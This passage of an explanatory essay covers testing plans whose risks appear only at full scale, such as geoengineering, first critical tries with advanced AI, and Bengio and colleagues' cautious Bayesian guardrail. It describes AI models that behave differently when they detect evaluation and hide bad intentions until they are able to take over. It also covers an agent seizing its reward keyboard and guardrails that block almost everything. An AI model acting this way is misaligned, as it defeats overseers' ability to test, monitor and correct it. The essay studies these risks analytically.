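AI agents that suspect they are being tested, like those in the sandbox experiments, are another case. Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said in a lecture that AI systems already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Like the fraudster, an agent that wanted to misbehave would have more to gain by doing so after release, when it controlled more.

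### Long delays and single chances

If a company replaces its junior engineers with AI agents, a one-year trial will show the savings but not the shortage of experienced engineers that may appear ten years later. Neither a sandbox nor a trial can speed up people's careers. A simulation can cover ten years in seconds, but its forecast is reliable only if its designers know how engineers gain experience and how many leave. The company can look at firms that stopped training juniors earlier. It can also check after a year whether its remaining juniors can still diagnose a fault on their own, though this helps only if the result predicts the later shortage.

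Other actions can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define the model), people can copy them freely, so the developer can't publish them to 1% of the world and withdraw them if something goes wrong. Before publishing, the developer can still test the model for dangerous abilities in a sandbox and study what people did with similar models.

Having only one chance is not alarming in itself. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical test of whether the water is poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody needs to worry. People have also succeeded at difficult things the first time, such as landing on the moon, by learning from safer situations that were similar enough to the real one.

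### Testing a way to cool the planet

Stratospheric geoengineering combines several of these difficulties. It would involve spraying sulphur dioxide high into the atmosphere to form a haze of droplets that reflects sunlight. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is 'Untested and Untestable'* quotes the philosopher Martin Bunzl, who says that doctors can test a vaccine on one person without endangering everyone else, but researchers cannot isolate part of the atmosphere for a test. In 2010, Bunzl and three climate scientists argued that nobody can test the method without using it at full scale.

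They accepted that aircraft or balloons could test the nozzles and the formation of the first droplets. But maintaining a haze would require continued spraying into air that already contains droplets, and theory predicts that the existing droplets would then grow and become less effective at cooling. Researchers could observe this growth only in a large haze, which would not stay in one place. Even a haze over the Arctic would probably cool areas as far south as 30 degrees north and weaken the African and Asian monsoons.

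Their other objection was that the weather would hide the effect of a small test. In 1991, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C the next year, the Asian monsoon weakened sharply, and the ozone layer thinned. Eruptions that released about 1.5 million tonnes in 2008 and 2 million in 2009 had no measurable effect on the climate. Simulations suggest that 5 million tonnes a year would cool the planet but also reduce summer rain in regions where more than 2 billion people depend on it. On this view, any test strong enough to reveal the effect on rain would be strong enough to cause harm.

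MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, reply that a weaker test can still be informative if it lasts longer. Researchers could switch the cooling on and off every few years and look for changes in the climate that follow the same rhythm. After N years, the standard error of the measured response, as a share of the response itself, is

1 / (s × u × √N),

where u is the strength of the test in watts per square metre, and s describes how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. MacMynowski and colleagues estimated s with a climate model. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take 3.7 watts per square metre, so a test at 1 watt would be a little over a quarter of that strength. For such a test, the formula gives:

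| Quantity | s | Error after 20 years | Error after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 27% | 17% |
| Rain and snow over land, worldwide | 0.66 | 34% | 21% |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 68% | 43% |
| Rain in India | 0.27 | 83% | 52% |

Halving the strength quadruples the required time. Ruling out only a very bad surprise takes less precision. According to MacMynowski and colleagues, ten years at 0.4 watts would be enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the temperature response to offsetting doubled carbon dioxide is at most 1.5°C larger than its estimated value. The formula gives an error of about 95% for that test, so it would be nearly useless for measuring the response but could still put an upper limit on it.

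This answers the objection about weather better than the one about droplets. The simulations dimmed the sun directly and contained no haze, so they cannot show how droplets grow. A ten-year test would also miss slower effects, such as changes in ocean currents. MacMynowski and colleagues assume that a weak test resembles a strong one because the model's global response is close to proportional, but its rainfall response is not in many regions. They accept that a test this large could fairly be called a small deployment. It could be hard to end, because suddenly stopping a strong programme would make the planet warm rapidly.

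Pinatubo provides evidence about the effects of a large haze, but its haze lasted only about a year. Land cools faster than the sea, and this temperature difference influences the monsoon. In the climate model, the change in Indian rain for each degree of global cooling was up to seven times as large for a two-year cycle as for gradual cooling. Pinatubo therefore probably exaggerates how much rain India would lose under a steady haze that cooled the planet by the same amount. Researchers can test their models against the eruption's effects, then use them to estimate the effects of a lasting haze. But neither Pinatubo nor a ten-year trial would reveal an error in the models' slowest processes.

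### The first critical try with advanced AI

People who study advanced AI disagree about a similar problem. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", when an AI is first capable enough that a failure would kill everyone. He grants that they can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems. But he says they can correct an AI only where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions where mistakes would be fatal.

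Yudkowsky also expects many problems to stay hidden until systems are dangerous. Researchers could try to produce these problems early in a laboratory, but this would work only if they foresaw all the important ones, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that still held later.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare this to choosing a dictator. Someone could first make a colleague the mock dictator of a town, but because the townspeople could still remove him, his behaviour would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers might trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity.

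In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try but denies that researchers can't learn about it from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often confuses these two claims. He thinks researchers can study deceptive AI in advance, for example, and he expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities gradually grow, which would avoid a single large jump. Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems are informative, so they disagree about how much of that information will still apply to a system that could overpower humanity.

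The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar case in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with more important work. If alignment is failing, he thinks people will see increasingly large failures well before one could kill everyone. A commenter replied that small steps do not remove the problem, because developers still have to move from systems whose failures they can observe to systems whose failures nobody would survive.

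Another commenter on Barak's post described how the series could stop being informative. Suppose AIs above capability level X can reliably hide bad intentions, and AIs can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study deceptive AIs only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The AIs they caught might also be unrepresentative, because they were the ones that hid their intentions badly.

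The rule of three limits the estimated chance of failure only if the next case is like the earlier ones. If a safety method has worked on 20 successive models and the next model is like them, the chance that the method fails is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. But if the next model is the first that could overpower its overseers, and this changes its behaviour, the 20 successes set no limit on that chance. Researchers who understood why the method worked could judge the risk better than this count allows, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to do so.

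The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. When models attacked real organisations during tests, the incidents were visible and survivable, as Barak predicted. But some models now recognise tests so well that researchers can't tell whether their good behaviour would continue outside them. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about this difference, among others, between early and critical cases.

Christiano has since warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He expects better grading and fixes for models that game their training to help for the next few generations (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. These views are compatible with his earlier reply, because researchers could learn a lot from early failures and still not learn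 enough in time.

Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, says Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Researchers could gather some evidence on this by using what they know about one generation of models to predict how the next will fail. Accurate predictions would support Barak and Christiano, while repeated surprises would support Yudkowsky and Soares. But even if every prediction were correct, none would have been tested on a model that could overpower its overseers.

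Carlsmith suggests trying to keep enough power in the hands of people and other systems that no single AI could ever take over. Those other systems might include AIs that watch one another, in which case people would depend on the AIs not joining forces. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this arrangement would also have to work the first time.

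## How should the system judge a plan whose effects remain unknown?

Suppose a company has run every safe test it can think of on its plan to let AI agents control a whole power grid. Several theories still fit the results, and they give different probabilities that the plan will cause a blackout. The company still has to approve or reject the plan, so it needs a rule for deciding based on these conflicting probabilities.

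### Averaging the theories or using the most alarming one

In this invented example, the company takes three theories seriously. The routine theory is that the agents run the grid about as well as human operators do. The sensor theory is that they sometimes act on faulty readings. The cascade theory is that agents at neighbouring substations react badly to one another, so one failure can spread across the grid. Each theory's weight is its probability given the evidence so far.

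| Theory | Weight | Chance of a blackout in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Sensor | 0.09 | 2% |
| Cascade | 0.01 | 50% |

The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues would average the three forecasts instead of relying on the single best theory, which here puts the risk at only 0.1%. The average is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.77%.

A guardrail with a 1% limit would approve the plan. But about two thirds of the 0.77% comes from the cascade theory, whose weight is hard to estimate. If the cascade theory had a weight of 0.015 and the routine theory had a weight of 0.895, the average would be 1.02%, and the guardrail would reject the plan.

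*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule. Suppose the system has several theories and one is correct, but it doesn't know which. If it follows the majority, it may ignore the correct theory. But the highest risk that any of the theories predicts cannot be lower than the true risk, so the system can safely act on that prediction. The rule drops theories that the evidence has made too implausible and uses the highest risk predicted by the rest.

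To define "plausible", rank the theories by weight and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Write P(harm | plan, τ) for the chance of harm according to theory τ. Then

P(harm | plan, true theory) ≤ the maximum of P(harm | plan, τ) over all plausible τ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every plan and at every time, provided that

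α < δ × (the true theory's weight before any data).

The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data, so the evidence tends to favour it. Unlucky data can reduce its weight, but the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of this weight to a share price that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of multiplying by 20, investors could expect to profit by buying the share and selling it if that happened. As long as the true theory keeps enough weight to count as plausible, the maximum cannot be lower than its forecast.

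If the company wants 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. It does not know which theory is true, so it has to allow for the possibility that it is the one with the lowest starting weight, 0.01. α must therefore be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. With α = 0.0004, all three theories are plausible, the cautious estimate is 50%, and the company rejects the plan.

### Which tests would change the answer?

Suppose the company can run small probes on pairs of substations. The cascade theory predicts a warning sign, such as two agents repeatedly reversing each other's settings, in 20% of these probes. The other theories predict one in 1%. After 20 probes without a sign, the cascade theory's weight is

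(0.01 × 0.8^20) / (0.01 × 0.8^20 + 0.99 × 0.99^20) ≈ 0.00014.

This is below α, so the rule drops the theory. Sixteen clean probes would have been enough. If the cascade theory were true, there would still be a 2.8% chance of 16 clean probes in a row, and δ allows for such bad luck.

The company still rejects the plan, because the sensor theory remains plausible and predicts a 2% risk. More probes of this kind would not help, since the sensor and routine theories predict the same results for them. The company needs a test for which the two theories make different predictions, such as feeding the agents faulty readings in a sandbox. If the sensor theory predicts a mistake in 30% of these tests and the other theories predict one in 2%, the rule drops the sensor theory after 17 tests without a mistake.

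| Evidence | Average risk | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before these tests | 0.77% | 50% |
| 20 clean probes | 0.28% | 2% |
| 20 clean probes and 17 clean sandbox tests | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The plan now passes. The final cautious estimate is slightly below the average because the cautious rule excludes the cascade theory, while the average still gives it a little weight. A company worried about rare disasters could require a plan to pass both tests.

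Now suppose that cascades start only once agents control most of the grid. The cascade theory then predicts a warning sign in 1% of small probes, as the other theories do, so clean probes no longer count against it, however many the company runs. The cautious rule therefore never approves the plan. After the sandbox tests, the average would be about 0.65%, so a guardrail that averages would approve the plan. To test the cascade theory, the company would need other evidence, such as a count of how many further failures each failure causes.

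### What if the true theory is missing?

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the predictor considers. If the real danger were a software fault that appears in none of the company's three theories, the inequality would not protect against it. A forum critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this makes the guarantee circular, because people could not confirm that the true theory is included without already knowing that the predictor's model of the world is adequate, and the guarantee was supposed to spare them that check.

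The company can sometimes discover that its list is incomplete. For example, if warning signs appeared in 60% of the probes, none of the three theories would explain the results well. But the list could still omit a dangerous mechanism even if its theories predict the results of harmless probes well, so the objection is still serious.

One reply is to consider every theory that people can write in words, mathematics or computer code, and to give shorter theories more weight at the start. Bengio and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper on consequence-invariant training. The true theory is then less likely to be left out, but its starting weight may be tiny. If each extra bit of length halves the weight, a theory 100 bits long starts with about 10⁻³⁰. Then α has to be smaller still, and the system must take seriously almost every alarming theory that the evidence has not decisively refuted.

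As a partial remedy, Cohen and Hutter suggest letting a mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period, then using the theories' weights at the end of that period as the new starting weights. The true theory could then start with quite a large weight. But the mentor's experience cannot reduce the weight of theories that differ from the true one only in what they predict about actions the mentor avoids.

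In practice, nobody can calculate the weights of all these theories or search through them for every plan. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both steps. They also hope to use partial theories, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could go wrong. Errors in these approximations could break the guarantee, and an agent might learn to write plans that exploit the errors.

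The predictor may also confuse harm with recorded harm. As long as the company's monitoring works, a theory about blackouts and a theory about recorded blackouts fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both theories will probably remain plausible, so the system can treat disabling the monitor as a potential harm even if nobody has ever done it.

### Comparing a plan with doing nothing

The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the predictor's averaged probability, and asks how much an action adds to the risk compared with abstaining. They define it for the decision to release or withhold one of the predictor's answers. For a plan, the calculation is

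increase = ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)],

where p is the predicted chance of harm if the company carries out the plan, and q is the chance if it does not. A negative result counts as zero. The guardrail blocks the plan if the increase reaches a chosen limit.

If the chance of a blackout is 0.1% with human operators and 0.77% with the agents, the log odds rise by about 2.05, so the odds are nearly eight times as high. Because the measure is relative, a limit on it can be stricter for small risks than for large ones. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block a plan that raises the risk from 0.001% to 0.01% but allow one that raises it from 10% to 20%. A company may therefore also want to limit the absolute increase in risk.

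Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 plans each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm and the increases add up, an initial risk of 0.1% would grow to about 96%, even though the guardrail had approved every plan. To keep the total increase to 1, the company could allow each plan only 0.01, which would limit the final risk to about 0.27%. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who uses the guardrail has to establish separately how the individual increases combine.

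The paper's theorems support a narrower claim than the one made by Iulian Serban, one of its authors, who is quoted in LawZero's announcement calling the Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorems measure safety against the probabilities that follow from the predictor's data and prior, which may differ from the true risks. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. If the grid company's records contain no information about cascades, a perfectly honest predictor could approve the plan and still count as safe under the theorem.

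### Can a cautious system approve anything new?

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions. The agent earned rewards, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged.

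This small test gives no strong reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice. It also showed that a guardrail's overall record can be misleading. At high values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. A guardrail can also get a high safety score by blocking nearly everything.

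Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter do. Their agent plans for the worst case among its most probable world models. It adds these models one by one, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. In the grid example, an agent with β = 95% would consider the routine and sensor theories, while one with β = 99.5% would also consider the cascade theory.

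Their proof explains both why such an agent is safe and why it is reluctant to try anything new. Take any event that has never happened, such as agents controlling the whole grid. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until that event, after which all reward stops forever. No observation made before the event can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering it and avoids the event. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

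(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the true model's starting weight, and c is the alarming model's starting weight as a share of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β has to be 99.999% to keep this chance below 1%.

The same argument applies to harmless and beneficial events, so the agent needs a mentor to go first. It is more likely to ask when the mentor seems able to get much more reward than the agent's own worst-case estimate. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and can do better, while asking ever more rarely. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

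Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in practice, arguing only informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real. A pessimistic system can therefore still improve on familiar plans. But a mentor has to try an unprecedented plan first, and may be no better than the predictor at judging whether it is safe. The agent is also an idealisation, computable only for very simple sets of models.

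### Refusing has consequences too

Liaw and Plaut assume that an action can do unlimited harm but bring only limited benefit, because a single action can be catastrophic, while an arbitrarily large benefit is rare. Their learner can also always abstain without penalty. These assumptions support refusing a doubtful plan to free up storage, but they are a poor reason to keep old control software with a known security hole, since keeping it is also risky.

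Suppose the most pessimistic plausible forecast is a 2% chance of a blackout if the company replaces its current software and 6% if it doesn't. A rule that rejects every plan above 1% would leave the company with the more dangerous option. The company should therefore forecast the effects of doing nothing as carefully as the effects of the plan. If both options exceed the limit, it can look for a safer alternative, such as disconnecting the software from the internet, before choosing between them.

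### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The limit on acceptable risk depends on a value judgement as well as a forecast. If the agents would save the company $2 million and a blackout would cost it $100 million, the company would break even at a 2% risk of a blackout. But some of the people who lose power would not share in the savings, and some may depend on medical equipment. A forecast cannot determine how much their losses should count.

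Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept this and leave it to people to define harm and set the limits. They add that defining harm well enough to withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their design requires explicit, audited criteria for deciding which outputs to release, so that others can at least see what the designers chose.

The choice of α is also a judgement. On the original evidence, the cautious estimate for the grid plan is 50% with α = 0.0004, 2% with α = 0.05 and 0.1% with α = 0.1. A company that wants approval could get it by choosing α = 0.1, so someone should fix α before seeing the plan. They should also consider how many actions the limit will cover. In the explosion experiment, 25 actions with a 10% risk each would cause an explosion in about 93% of runs, even if the guardrail knew every risk exactly.

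### When is a probe worth its risk?

A probe can improve a decision only if at least one of its possible results would change that decision. The company estimates the probe's value by comparing the expected gain from better decisions with the probe's expected cost.

Under the cautious rule, the company rejects the grid plan and saves nothing. If all 37 tests come out clean, it can approve the plan. The average risk would then be 0.11%, an expected loss of about $110,000, which leaves about $1.9 million of the savings. Under the original weights, there is about a 52% chance that every test is clean, so the tests are worth nearly $1 million. If each of the 20 probes on the real grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500,000 local outage, their expected cost is $10,000. The probes are worth running if the company has also made sure that an outage could not do irreparable damage.

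The company should run the sandbox tests first. There is about a 35% chance that at least one of them reveals a mistake, and the company could then investigate before it risks anything on the real grid.

If cascades give no early warning, the cautious rule will reject the plan whatever the small probes show, so running them would risk $10,000 for no benefit. If the probes can reveal cascades, they are also useful to a company that averages. A single warning sign in the first probe would raise its estimate from 0.77% to 8.6% and reverse its decision.

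A failed probe may also prevent later ones. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) studies robots exploring hazardous places, where a failure ends the robot's data collection. The experiments change only the rule for ranking possible paths, and keep the robot's sensors, risk model and planner the same. Taking risk into account can preserve the amount of information the robot actually collects, because it helps the robot avoid failing early.

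The grid company would be in a similar position if a regulator stopped its trials after the first outage. If each probe had a 10% chance of causing an outage, the company would complete an average of about 8 clean probes out of a planned 20. With a 1% chance, it would complete about 18. The riskier probes would therefore have to be more than twice as informative to be worth choosing, even before counting the damage from outages.

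An AI agent may value information that people would never want it to collect. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that does not know whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on a number someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out, because it could use the answer in all its later decisions. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would consider the possibility that its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and so would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally and do not claim that pessimism solves the problem. People vetting a plan for such an experiment should count what the agent could do with the answer as part of the risk.
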